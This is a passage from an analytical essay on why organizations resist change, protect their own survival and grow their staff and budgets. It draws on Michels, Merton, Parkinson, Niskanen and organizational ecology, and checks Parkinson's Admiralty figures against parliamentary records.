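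Shaw and Hill's third prediction, meant to capture goal transformation, was that administrators on larger wikis would undo more of the edits made by other experienced contributors. They found that a 1 percent rise in accounts was associated with a 5 percent rise in such reversals, with the experienced contributors' total edits held constant. This is a poor measure of whether survival has replaced the original goal, because an administrator may undo an edit to protect personal influence or the quality of the page, and neither has much to do with keeping the wiki in existence.

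The findings are averages, and Shaw and Hill note that some wikis were more robustly democratic than others. They also contrast their results with an earlier study of Wikipedia by Piotr Konieczny (2009). According to *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022), it was still unclear whether open-source software projects develop conventional power structures or offer a democratic alternative.

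Shaw and Hill studied Wikia again in 2018, with Nathan TeBlunthuis, and *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) cites both studies. In the later one, they found that norms tended to become entrenched as wikis aged, and that quality control may have limited growth by discouraging newcomers. This suggests that leaders can tighten their hold on an organization in ways that make it less likely to grow.

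### Officials who come to serve the rules

Michels' process depends on leaders who want to keep their positions. Robert Merton's 1940 account of how officials come to treat rules as ends does not require ambition, because even a junior clerk with no power to protect can become devoted to the rules through training and habit.

Merton drew on the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", in which a skill that used to work becomes a handicap once conditions change. Merton illustrates this with chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings and come just as readily when the same bell summons them to slaughter. Officials whose training has served them well may likewise fail to notice that a new situation requires a different response. Over time, rules introduced for technical reasons acquire a moral standing of their own.

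People who dislike how a private firm treats them can take their business elsewhere, but people who dislike how a government office treats them often have no alternative. Usually no other office can grant them citizenship, for example. Their elected representatives may not be able to help either. Merton repeats a report that officials who feel slighted by a newly elected superior withhold information until he makes mistakes, or bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. In this account, permanent staff use their knowledge to escape an elected leader's control, much as the elected leaders Michels described used theirs to escape control by the members.

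Merton illustrated how rules could become ends, but he did not compare agencies, so his account does not establish how often this happens. It is also a weak explanation for why organizations survive. Devotion to procedure can keep an agency doing the same work after the need has passed, but it can also prevent the agency from making a change that would save it.

Michels and Merton both describe people who start to value a means for its own sake. In instrumental convergence, by contrast, the means matters only while it serves the goal, so Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to protect itself if staying switched on stopped helping it to play.

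### How much of the law holds up

The early steps of Michels' argument are the strongest. Large organizations have to delegate, and people who do a job full time learn things others don't. Even Jacobin, which considers him a flawed theorist, grants that large parties at least tend to come under the control of their professional officials.

His claim that leaders become hard to replace needs more qualification. Michels allowed that members who need leaders can still change them, usually when a rival comes forward, but he thought established leaders generally defeated or absorbed such rivals. The printers' union kept a rival party going permanently, which shows that this outcome is not inevitable, though the union had advantages that few others share.

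The last step, from leaders who depend on their posts to an organization that puts survival first, has the least support. The main evidence for it is the SPD, where the members' own preference for reform explains much of the same behavior. The Townsend movement, which Messinger studied, is a clearer case of goal displacement, but its ordinary members changed along with their leaders, whereas Michels described leaders who betray a more radical membership.

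"Law" is therefore too strong a word, and Michels' wording was more careful in the original German than in the English translation. In the German, as Drochon points out, whoever says "organization" says only "tendency to oligarchy". The political scientist Giovanni Sartori proposed calling it a bronze law instead. In the 1915 edition, Michels named two forces that work against oligarchy: democracy encourages people to criticize and control their leaders, and it gives rise to competing parties. He had dropped this explicit list by 1925, and in later life he supported Mussolini.

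*Parties, Political*, an encyclopedia entry, also points to competition between parties, faulting Michels for concentrating on the SPD and neglecting the party system around it. Leaders who no longer have to answer to their members may still have to win votes from people outside the party. This limits how far they can put their own security first, because a party that stops offering voters anything they want can lose them to another.

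## Why administrative staff multiply

Michels explained why officials guard an organization they depend on, but officials can do that without hiring anyone. The naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson offered the best-known explanation of why offices grow. *Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955), an essay for The Economist, starts from the remark that work expands to fill the time available for it. Its example is an elderly lady who spends all day sending a postcard to her niece, including an hour looking for her spectacles and twenty minutes deciding whether to take an umbrella to the postbox.

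"Parkinson's law" now usually refers to this remark, but Parkinson used the name for his claim that staff numbers in public offices rise at much the same rate whether the work grows, shrinks or disappears. If paperwork can take up any amount of time, the number of staff need have little to do with the amount of work.

### From one official to seven

Parkinson's explanation assumes that officials want subordinates rather than rivals, and that they make work for each other. He illustrates this with a civil servant called A, who feels overworked, perhaps only because he is middle-aged and slowing down. A could resign, but he would lose his pension. He could share the work with a colleague, B, but B would then compete with him for promotion when their superior retires. So A asks for two assistants, C and D. He needs two because a single assistant would be almost his equal and his only possible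 successor, whereas two will each worry that the other may be promoted.

In time C complains of overwork too, and A recommends two assistants for him. To avoid conflict between C and D, A has to recommend two more for D. Once E, F, G and H have arrived, A is almost certain of his promotion, and seven people are doing the work he used to do alone.

All of them are busy. When a letter comes in, E decides it is F's business. F drafts a reply, C rewrites it and consults D, and D asks G to deal with it. G then goes on leave and hands the file to H. H writes a note that goes back through D to C, who revises the reply again for A. A strikes out the additions, corrects the grammar and ends up with the reply he would have written alone. He also has to settle his subordinates' leave, transfers and quarrels, so he goes home later than ever.

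In Parkinson's story, A wants a promotion, and having subordinates helps him get it. The department grows as a side effect of its members pursuing their own interests, though none of them wants it to grow. Economists later attributed growth to agency heads who seek larger budgets, but Parkinson's explanation requires only an ambitious official in the middle ranks.

### The formula

Parkinson then stated his law in mathematical form, for any public department "not actually at war":

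x = (2kᵐ + p) / n

Here x is the number of new staff needed each year, and k is the number of officials seeking promotion by appointing subordinates. The exponent m is the number of working hours spent answering internal memos, p is the number of years between an official's appointment and retirement, and n is the number of units the department administers, such as ships. The percentage increase is 100x divided by the previous year's total staff. Parkinson announced that this figure would always lie between 5.17 and 6.56 percent, however much work there was.

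In a department of 100 people where 3 officials seek promotion, memos take 2 hours, careers last 40 years and there are 10 ships, Parkinson's formula gives (2 × 3² + 40) / 10 = 5.8 new staff, an increase of 5.8 percent. The inputs were chosen so that the result would fall within Parkinson's range. If memos take 4 hours, the increase is 20.2 percent, and if they take 100 hours, the number of recruits has 48 digits. Halving the number of ships doubles recruitment, although the law is supposed to hold regardless of the work.

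The formula's units do not match either, because it adds a quantity based on people and hours to a number of years. A blog post also called *Parkinson's Law* (2023) makes this objection and proposes a replacement based on steady exponential growth, under which a staff growing 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years. The replacement assumes a constant growth rate, so it is not evidence that departments grow this way.

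Parkinson was joking about the mathematics. He ends the essay by comparing himself to a botanist, whose job is to say how fast weeds grow and not to remove them. In the book that followed, *Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1957), he thanks a mathematician "with whose science the reader is occasionally blinded". He was more serious about the behavior he described. According to The Irish Times' *Why work will always expand to fill the available time*, the idea came to him in 1944 at a joint army and navy headquarters, where his superiors were deluging him with paperwork. The essay's staffing figures are also meant to be real, so it is reasonable to check them.

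### The Admiralty's staff after 1914

Parkinson chose the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, because he thought its responsibilities were easier to measure than those of most departments. According to his table, between 1914 and 1928 the number of capital ships in commission fell from 62 to 20, and the number of officers and men fell from 146,000 to 100,000. Over the same period, the number of Admiralty officials rose 78 percent, from 2,000 to 3,569. People still cite these figures as fact, for example in *Many more Admirals than ships* (Redwood, 2026).

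Hansard (1924), the official record of Parliament, gives 3,569 as the number of people employed at the Admiralty on 1 February 1924, up from 2,072 in July 1914. Parkinson misdates the 3,569 figure to 1928, and his 1928 figures for the dockyards come from the same parliamentary answer. The Admiralty count also includes messengers and charwomen, whom his table counts as "officials".

The date matters because the staff was shrinking by 1928. It was down to 3,328 by October 1925, and a minister's answer in Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff* gives 3,195 for October 1927. The navy gained about 3,000 men between early 1924 and late 1927. Even at the law's lowest rate of growth, the Admiralty would have had about 4,300 staff by late 1927. The 1924 figure includes a chart-making establishment that later counts may leave out, but a minister confirmed in March 1925 that nearly 200 posts had been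 cut across headquarters and the outlying establishments (Hansard, 1925). Headquarters' civilian staff then fell from 2,937 in 1927 to 2,680 in 1932, according to another answer in Hansard.

All the growth in Parkinson's example took place between 1914 and 1924, a period that includes the First World War. He had limited his law to departments not at war, so he left the Second World War out of his other example, the Colonial Office.

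Parkinson also says that the Admiralty's staff grew from 8,118 in 1935 to 33,788 in 1954. These numbers cannot continue his earlier series, because headquarters had fewer than 3,000 civilians in 1932. He had probably switched to a broader count, since the Admiralty employed 8,917 non-industrial civilians across all its sites in 1927. Redwood combines the two series, which makes it look as if 3,569 officials had become 33,788.

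The Colonial Office fits the law better. It had 372 officials in 1935, 450 in 1939, 1,139 in 1947 and 1,661 in 1954, by which time colonies were becoming independent. Parkinson divided each total percentage increase in peacetime by the number of years and got annual growth of 5.24 percent before the war and 6.55 percent after it. Compounded annually, as his formula requires, the rates are 4.9 and 5.5 percent, and the first is below the minimum he claimed. The growth is still large, but he does not say what the new officials did, and preparing a colony for independence may take more office work than running it.

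### Ambition or new work?

In 1927 the Admiralty still had over 50% more staff than in 1914, although the navy was nearly a third smaller. Its political head, William Bridgeman, had already given Parliament a written explanation, printed in Hansard (1925). He wrote that almost every section had been understaffed in 1914 and that routine tasks had become more complicated. One step in preparing a pay list now took twelve calculations instead of four. The list of naval stores had grown from 33,000 items to 76,000. Ships now burned oil instead of Welsh coal, so the Admiralty had to find foreign supplies and run its own tankers.

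Bridgeman also broke down the increase in the largest department, which handled accounts and had grown from 424 people to 667. Of the 243 extra staff, 97 dealt with a new marriage allowance for sailors and with payments that now went out weekly instead of monthly. Another 44 did the temporary work of issuing war medals and prize money. If his figures are right, new or temporary tasks account for at least 58 percent of the increase.

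He was defending his own ministry, and some of his reasons resemble Parkinson's second assumption. The Treasury had tightened its control of spending, which meant more letters about more matters in greater detail. Officials in one ministry were making work for officials in another, though they did so to save public money.

Parkinson anticipated the objection about new technology and replied that dockyard officials, who would have had to deal with it, had increased by only 40 percent, against nearly 80 percent in Whitehall. But much of the new work Bridgeman listed was on pay, pensions and welfare, which fell on headquarters. The Admiralty had also taken on new strategic work. In *The Making of the Modern Admiralty*, Hamilton describes the postwar decision to keep a peacetime Naval Staff that took account of the lessons of the war.

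Parliament's Select Committee on Estimates thought the Admiralty could make substantial cuts without harming the navy's efficiency, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *British Admiralty* (1928). A minister quoted in Hansard (1928) pointed out that the committee had also called comparisons between the numbers of staff and sailors misleading. Both judgments are plausible, because an office can have good reasons for most of its growth and still employ more people than it needs. Parkinson's totals cannot show how many of the extra staff were needed.

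### Parkinson's story as a mathematical model

Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, replaced the joke formula with a working model of promotion. Each year a junior official has a probability p of promotion and receives r new subordinates on being promoted. A fraction γ of the staff quits, and officials retire after a fixed number of years. If q is the share of junior staff who reach retirement in a given year, the staff as a whole eventually multiplies each year by

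(1 − γ + (r − 1)p) × (1 − q)

Suppose that 1 percent of staff quit each year, 5 percent of juniors are promoted and each promotion brings in two subordinates. The department then grows by 4 percent a year before retirements. With 40-year careers, retirements reduce this by only about 0.2 percentage points, to 3.8 percent. If each promotion brings in only one subordinate, the department shrinks by 1 percent a year even before retirements, so its growth depends on Parkinson's insistence that assistants come in pairs.

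The model shows that Parkinson's story is consistent and that growth is not inevitable, since a department can hold its size steady by promoting fewer people or giving them fewer assistants. Klimek and colleagues did not fit the growth model to any department's staffing records, so the Irish Times goes too far when it concludes that the law has stood up to rigorous mathematical analysis. They did use data from 197 countries and territories, but to study a different idea of Parkinson's, that cabinets work badly once they have more than about 20 members.

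Parkinson's model includes no measure of work, so it cannot distinguish staff growth caused by ambition from growth caused by need. A department with a real backlog would also promote people and give them assistants. The model leaves out budgets too, though in practice someone has to agree to pay for the assistants. For instance, the Treasury reviewed the Admiralty's extra posts, and the Gates Foundation has capped its own operating costs.

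### Larger organizations and the share of administrators

From data on American state employment agencies and their local offices, the sociologist Peter Blau (1970) concluded that administrators make up a smaller share of the staff in larger organizations. One might expect the opposite if officials multiplied as Parkinson described. In Blau's account, larger organizations divide into more specialized units, which need administrators to coordinate them. But the number of units rises more and more slowly as an organization grows, and one supervisor can oversee more people if they do similar work.

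*A model of classical organizational structure* instead derives from standard management principles that the administrative share rises as an organization grows, falling only during temporary stages. *Size, Technology, Complexity, and Structural Differentiation* found that how finely an organization divided its labor depended more on the range of its tasks than on its size, although the evidence that either was a cause was moderate. That fits Bridgeman's defense of the Admiralty, which had fewer ships to look after but more kinds of work.

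Blau's finding counts against the idea that large organizations inevitably become top-heavy, but it does not refute Parkinson, because Blau compared administrators with other staff and Parkinson compared staff with work. If an agency had twice as many clerks and twice as many supervisors as it needed, its administrative share would still look normal. Comparing large and small agencies also reveals little about what happens within one agency over time. Blau's theory explained the differences between 134 American universities better than it explained the changes within them over nine years.

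### When the work shrinks

In *Growth and Decline Processes in Organizations* (1975), John Freeman and Michael Hannan followed school districts as enrollment rose and fell. Support staff increased with enrollment but decreased more slowly when enrollment declined. In an invented example, a district with 100 teachers and 40 support staff expands to 120 teachers and 48 support staff when enrollment rises by a fifth. When the extra pupils leave, it goes back to 100 teachers but keeps 45 support staff. A few such cycles would leave it with far more support staff than it started with, even though no one had intended that growth.

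This result supports a weaker claim than Parkinson's. In his account, staff multiply even as their work disappears, whereas these districts added support staff when they had more pupils and cut them reluctantly when they had fewer. Member interest could explain the reluctance, because people fight harder to keep their own jobs than to create jobs for strangers. But a half-empty school still needs a caretaker and a bus route, and a district that expects its pupils to return may sensibly keep experienced staff. Staff counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but it would help to know whether the surviving posts had fixed duties or influential holders.

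Enrollment in American schools is declining again. *The Enrollment Decline Windfall* (Scafidi, 2025) argues that this leaves more resources for the pupils who remain. According to Education Next's *School Districts with Declining Enrollments Have Higher Funding, More Staff Per Pupil*, Scafidi and Matthew Lee also report that shrinking districts have more staff per pupil. EdChoice, which Milton and Rose Friedman founded to promote school choice, published Scafidi's report. DeMatthews and Shin (2025), in *NEPC Review*, dismiss the report as an unsophisticated treatment of a complex subject.

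The staff-to-pupil ratio is weak evidence of self-interested growth because it rises whenever pupils leave faster than staff, even if a district hires nobody. Many districts did hire, but Edunomics Lab's *K-12 Financial Landscape* attributes the surge to federal relief money. It found a large increase in non-teaching specialists and aides, and smaller increases in teachers. Officials who already wanted more subordinates could not have paid for them before the money arrived, so the timing of the hiring depended on an outside funder.

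## Why heads of agencies and firms seek larger budgets

An official who wants more assistants needs money for them, which in government usually comes from a legislature. The economist William Niskanen tried to explain why legislatures pay for more than they should. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he proposed that the head of a public agency, or "bureau", tries to get the largest budget possible. He expanded the idea into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, in 1971.

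Niskanen listed what agency heads might care about, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the agency is to run and to change. He claimed that a larger budget helps with all of these. He did not assume that agency heads were greedy. Even an official who cares little about money needs funds to make changes in the public interest. This resembles Bostrom's later argument about resources, because officials who want different things all want a bigger budget. The claim is doubtful for at least one item on the list, though, since a large agency is often harder to run than a small one.

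### An offer the legislature can only accept or refuse

*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) sets out the 1971 model before criticizing it. Suppose a highway agency resurfaces Q miles of road a year, and count money in thousands of dollars. The legislature values the work at B = aQ − bQ², so each extra mile is worth less to it than the one before. The work costs C = cQ + dQ², so each extra mile costs more than the one before. The agency's head knows both formulas, but the legislators know only what the work is worth to them. The head offers to resurface a number of miles for a fixed total budget, and the legislators can either accept the offer or get no resurfacing.

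The efficient output is the one that makes the net benefit, B − C, as large as possible:

B − C = (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q²

An extra mile adds (a − c) − 2(b + d)Q to this. The net benefit stops rising when that expression reaches zero, which happens at

Q = (a − c) / (2(b + d))

The head wants the largest B instead. The legislature will pay up to B rather than have no roads resurfaced, so the head's only constraint is that the budget must cover the cost. The two are equal when (a − c)Q = (b + d)Q², or

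Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This is twice the efficient output, because the net benefit starts at zero, peaks at the efficient output and falls back to zero an equal distance beyond it. The head keeps adding miles until the losses on the excess miles cancel the gains on the worthwhile ones.

With a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 0.5, the efficient output is 60/3 = 20 miles. The work is then worth 1,600 and costs 1,000, for a net benefit of 600. The agency resurfaces 40 miles, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400, so the net benefit is zero. At that point another mile costs 80 and is worth 20.

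Niskanen pointed out that an auditor looking for waste in this agency would find none, because it does each job as cheaply as possible. But the agency does too many jobs, and to detect this the auditor would have to ask what a smaller program would cost.

The result changes if the work is cheap. With c = 10, the budget would not equal the cost until 60 miles, but the legislature's valuation peaks at a/2b = 50 miles. The head stops there because more roads would bring in less money. The efficient output is 30 miles. The legislature values the 50 miles at 2,500 and they cost 1,750, so the agency has 750 more than it needs for the work. It could spend this slack on unnecessary staff, such as Parkinson's surplus assistants, which it could not afford in the first case.

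The model also implies that the public has little reason to defend an agency from closure if the agency's output brings the public no net benefit. Niskanen expected the agency's officials and suppliers to defend it instead. In a numerical example from 1968, suppliers gained about 3,470 from selling to a bureau and 1,250 from selling to a competitive industry. Road contractors would then lose more than drivers if the highway agency closed, as we would expect when outsiders who profit from an organization keep it open.

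### Why would legislators accept such a bad bargain?

The agency's head needs the legislators to believe that no better offer is available. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains that in Niskanen's model the agency does this by exaggerating the cost of any smaller output. If it tells the legislators that 20 miles would cost almost as much as 40, they see no point in asking for 20.

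Niskanen's other explanation was that legislators leave each agency to a committee, whose members usually want more of its services than their colleagues do. The committee puts a single large budget to the full legislature, which approves it because the alternative is nothing. Miller and Moe replied that the committee, rather than the agency, is then making the take-it-or-leave-it offer, so much of the blame lies with how the legislature organizes itself. They also cited budgeting studies that found appropriations committees frugal. They thought Niskanen's model applied most realistically to a school board that asks local voters to approve a tax, since voters cannot bargain with the board or amend its proposal.

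Miller and Moe then let the sponsor bargain. In their model, a committee pays a flat price per unit and decides how many units to buy. If the committee first reveals how much it would buy at each price, the agency's head can choose the price that brings in the most money. If the committee keeps this secret and makes the agency go first, the head has to say how much the agency would supply at each price. The head secures the largest budget at any given price by offering the most output that price will cover. In doing so, the head unintentionally reveals the agency's true average cost, which the committee uses to buy the efficient amount.

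The table applies their formulas to the highway agency. It also includes an agency head who makes Niskanen's all-or-nothing offer but wants slack instead of a large budget.

| Arrangement | Miles if c = 40 | Sponsor's gain | Agency's slack | Miles if c = 10 | Sponsor's gain | Agency's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's bureau | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 750 |
| Same offer, head wants slack | 20 | 0 | 600 | 30 | 0 | 1,350 |
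| Committee reveals its demand | 24 | 576 | 0 | 25 | 625 | 688 |
| Committee hides its demand | 20 | 600 | 0 | 30 | 1,350 | 0 |

Even a committee that reveals its demand does far better than Niskanen's legislature. When the work is cheap, that committee gets 25 miles resurfaced, though 30 would be efficient, so an agency head who wants the largest possible budget can make government too small. Niskanen had suggested contracting the work out to private firms, but by Miller and Moe's formulas, a contractor with no competitors would resurface only 12 miles when the work is expensive if the committee revealed its demand, and 15 if it did not.

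A real legislature would struggle to hide its demand from an agency it has funded for decades, since last year's budget is public. According to *The sponsor strikes back*, a sponsor can also get a better deal by publicly committing to buy less than it wants. But a sponsor may have its own reasons for wanting large programs, in which case it will reinforce the agency's tendency to produce too much.

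Scholars dispute how much control American legislators have over agencies. *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) reviews the argument over the Federal Trade Commission, which critics accused of running out of control in the 1970s. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that the makeup and demands of congressional subcommittees had influenced the commission's controversial decisions. The political scientist James Q. Wilson objected that agencies answer to the president as well as to Congress. If the two send conflicting signals, officials have more room to improvise.

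### Officials who would rather have something else

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974) that a head gains little from money that the agency must spend on its output, and gains mainly from the discretionary budget, the part left over after necessary costs. In the table, a head who wants slack resurfaces the efficient 20 miles, collects 1,600 for work that costs 1,000, and keeps 600. The legislature is no better off than before, but the agency produces half as much, and an auditor could now find the extra 600.

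Niskanen adopted a more complicated account of officials' motives in 1975. In a chapter for Blais and Dion's *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (1991), a collection of appraisals of his theory, he eventually agreed that officials seek a larger discretionary budget rather than a larger total one. This was a substantial retreat, because the prediction of double the efficient output depends on the original assumption. The revised theory predicts that government services will be overpriced, rather than oversupplied.

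Patrick Dunleavy's *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) raises a different objection, that senior officials gain little from the part of a department's budget that it passes on to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies, which may be much of the total. They can also improve their working lives without growth. Dunleavy argued that they would rather advise on policy in small, elite units close to ministers and leave large routine operations to others. From 1988 the British government moved much of its ministries' routine work into separate executive agencies. Senior officials who measured their success by the size of their departments should have strongly resisted this, but they mostly went along with it. Their response fits Dunleavy's theory, though ministers had ordered the change and the officials may have had little choice.

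Wilson argues in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that heads of agencies chiefly want autonomy. A new task may bring money, but it may also bring rivals, closer supervision or the risk of scandal. J. Edgar Hoover kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of drug enforcement for many years, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents, even though the work would have justified hiring more of them. Autonomy, like money, is useful for nearly any purpose, so Wilson's account doesn't contradict the general idea of instrumental convergence. But it shows that widely useful things can conflict with each other, and that an agency head may turn down resources to avoid interference.

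### What officials gain from growth and what they say they want

Economists who believed that officials seek growth often assumed that growth would raise the officials' salaries. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, tested this on white-collar employees of the American federal government and found no significant positive relationship between agency growth and salaries. They give more detail in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994), with a sample of 15,000 employees in 45 agencies in 1980 and 1985. Only one of their many tests showed a statistically significant positive effect of agency growth on pay. In that test, doubling an agency's size would have raised salaries by 4.4 percent relative to an agency that did not grow. The effect was no longer significant when they left out the Department of Defense.

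Civil service rules explain most of this. Federal employees are on a national pay scale, and Congress usually raises everyone's pay by the same percentage. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, and outsiders can enter at many levels, so they compete with existing staff for any new senior posts. Supervisors can also reward people more easily by reclassifying their jobs into a higher grade. Johnson and Libecap estimate that this practice added about 3 percent to the typical employee's salary between 1980 and 1985, without any agency having to grow.

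The pattern over a longer period is similar. Between 1949 and 1990, state and local government employment grew by 292 percent and federal civilian employment by 63 percent. Average federal pay stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times the state and local average throughout, although state and local pay should have gained on federal pay if growth raised salaries.

These findings are stronger evidence against Parkinson's account of ambitious officials than against Niskanen's account of agency heads, because nearly all the employees in the sample were well below the top. An agency head might still gain a reputation or a better later job from the agency's growth, and a study of salaries would not detect either. But pay was the easiest benefit on Niskanen's list to measure, and for most federal officials it hardly depended on their agency's size.

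Julie Dolan, a political scientist at Macalester College, compared the spending preferences of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career federal managers. Her study, reported in Government Executive (2002), used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997. Of the 15 government programs she asked about, the executives were keener than the public to spend more on only two, the environment and foreign aid. Among the public, 47 percent wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

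Dolan found little sign that the executives were frugal in general but generous toward their own agencies. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on three areas their department handled, health care, child care and AIDS research, and they considered public schools more deserving of an increase.

As Dolan acknowledged, the executives knew more about current spending than the public did, and people who complain about government waste still tend to ask for more of particular programs. Being more frugal than the public is therefore not very demanding. An official also risks nothing by recommending restraint to a researcher, but one who does so in a budget negotiation may lose staff to a department that asked for more. Still, Niskanen's theory is about what officials want, and it is hard to reconcile with officials who ranked other departments'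 programs above their own.

If government workers wanted government to grow for their own benefit, they could also vote for it. After adjusting for education, age, earnings and other characteristics, Johnson and Libecap found that federal employees were no more likely to vote in 1984 and 1986 than employees of private firms. State and local employees were more likely to vote, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Johnson and Libecap cite a Michigan survey in which state employees, like the general electorate, preferred a cut in state spending. They also cite work by André Blais, Donald Blake and Stéphane Dion, who found that American public employees leaned only modestly toward the Democrats, the party those researchers assumed to favor bigger government.

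### Company managers who want growth

Economists had been making a similar argument about companies since the 1950s. Shareholders own a large company but salaried managers run it, and the managers may care more about its size than its profit. William Baumol proposed in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959) that managers try to sell as much as possible while earning just enough profit to satisfy shareholders.

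Miller and Moe note that a manager who maximizes sales would behave exactly like an agency head who maximizes a budget, if both faced the same market. Suppose, then, that a company has the highway agency's costs in the low-cost case (c = 10) and can sell Q units at a price of 100 − 2Q. An owner maximizing profit would sell 18 units at 64 each and make 810. Baumol's manager would sell 25 at 50 each, which raises sales from 1,152 to 1,250 but cuts profit to about 688. If the shareholders insisted on a profit of 750, the manager could sell just under 23 units. The shareholders limit the company's size by demanding money back, a power that Niskanen's legislature lacks.

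Robin Marris, in *The Economic Theory of "Managerial" Capitalism* (1964), argued that managers pursue the company's rate of growth rather than its size. A growing company creates senior posts, so its managers can all be promoted without displacing one another. The main restraint in his theory is the threat of takeover. A company that sacrifices too much profit to growth becomes cheap relative to its assets, and a buyer may acquire it and dismiss the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore limit how fast they expand the company. Survival and growth conflict in this theory, although Omohundro and Bostrom list both as instrumental goals.

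Michael Jensen gave the best-known modern version of this argument in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He defined free cash flow as the cash left over once a company has funded every project expected to earn at least the cost of the capital it uses. Paying this money out to shareholders would maximize the company's value, but it would also shrink the resources managers control, and they might later have to ask investors for funds and explain what the money was for. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Higher oil prices in the 1970s brought it large amounts of cash, and managers kept spending heavily on exploration that earned less than the cost of capital. Some bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil acquired the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen's remedy was debt, because a company can be forced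 into bankruptcy for failing to pay interest but not for cutting its dividend.

Managers have a clearer financial motive for growth than federal officials do. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), put the elasticity of chief executives' pay with respect to company size at about one-third, so a company ten times as large as another pays its chief executive roughly twice as much. They attribute this to competition for talent. A slightly better decision is worth more in a larger company, so the largest companies bid the most for the best managers. If they are right, a mediocre manager who made a company bigger would not necessarily deserve or receive the pay of someone hired to run a big one.

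Comparing large and small companies therefore cannot show that expansion itself raises executives' pay. *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay* (2005), by Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein, offers more direct evidence. Chief executives who chose to expand their companies tended to earn more afterwards, even after controlling for share performance, and those who shrank them did not take a matching pay cut. Boards may have been rewarding expansions that they expected to succeed, so the result does not prove that the growth was wasteful. Even so, expanding carries little risk for managers paid this way, and they have little to gain by returning money to shareholders instead.

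Profitable companies often have both spare cash and good reasons to invest, which makes it hard to tell self-interested growth from sensible growth. In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer tried to separate the two by studying 11 companies that had received large sums from winning or settling lawsuits. The money did not improve the companies' investment opportunities, so managers working for the shareholders should have paid most of it out. The managers generally kept it in the company instead. The sample was very small, but Blanchard and his colleagues concluded that the managers were trying to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves still in charge.

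## Why selection favors organizations that resist change

Michels, Parkinson and Niskanen all explained organizations' behavior by what people inside them want. The sociologists John Freeman and Michael Hannan developed an explanation in which those wants matter much less. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they proposed applying models of competition and selection to whole populations of organizations, an approach that became known as organizational ecology.

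Hannan and Freeman thought the mix of organizations in a society changes mainly because new ones open and old ones fail. Most researchers at the time assumed that leaders notice when conditions change and adapt their organizations to suit. Hannan and Freeman doubted that leaders do this often or fast enough to account for most of the change we see. Suppose that most grocers in a town serve customers over a counter in 1950, and most run self-service shops in 1980. The grocers may have converted their shops, or they may have carried on unchanged until they closed, while newcomers opened the self-service shops. The town would look the same either way, so a researcher would have to follow individual shops from year to year to find out which happened.

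*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) summarizes why organizational ecologists expect so little from adaptation. Reorganizing is expensive and provokes resistance, so leaders often abandon it. Leaders also know only part of what is happening inside and outside the organization, so they may choose the wrong change. Even if they choose a sensible one, conditions may have changed by the time they have carried it out.

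Structural inertia is an organization's resistance to changing its core features. Hannan and Freeman treated it as relative to the organization's surroundings, so an organization has high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than conditions change. A firm that reorganizes every five years would have high inertia in an industry that changes every year, but low inertia in one that changes once in a generation.

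### How reliability leads to resistance

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman published an explanation of why inert organizations are so common, even though rigidity looks like a handicap. It starts with the customers, investors and other outsiders an organization depends on, who may value reliability more than efficiency, as Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*. For example, the American airline Eastern guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle, and on June 12, 1961, it brought out an extra aircraft for one person who did not fit on the scheduled flight. Eastern lost money on the extra flight, but the publicity was worth more than the loss.

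Outsiders also want organizations to be accountable, meaning able to document how they used their resources and why they made their decisions. A hospital can show that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedures, even though it cannot promise that the patient will recover.

To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to do its work in much the same way each day, whoever is on duty. It does this by formalizing its goals and standardizing its routines. These routines make it hard to change, because staff have learned them and people who benefit from the existing arrangements defend them. Outsiders who favor reliable organizations therefore unintentionally favor rigid ones too. Organizations that keep reorganizing lose customers and funds and fail more often, so most of the survivors are organizations that resist change.

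Nobody in this account aims at inertia. Passengers want a seat, managers want passengers, and staff want to keep doing work they know. Members' interests make each organization harder to change, but staff in the organizations that fail may defend their routines too. The rigid organizations have an advantage because outsiders prefer reliability.

The argument may also explain why the rule-bound officials Merton described are so common. If outsiders reward predictability, an office of such officials may outlast one whose staff judge each case on its merits.

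Inertia is different from an effort to survive, such as Basil O'Connor's search for a new mission after polio. An inert organization might carry on as before while demand for its work disappeared. Hannan and Freeman claim that, on average, organizations run a greater risk by trying to change than by staying as they are.

### Why changing the core is risky

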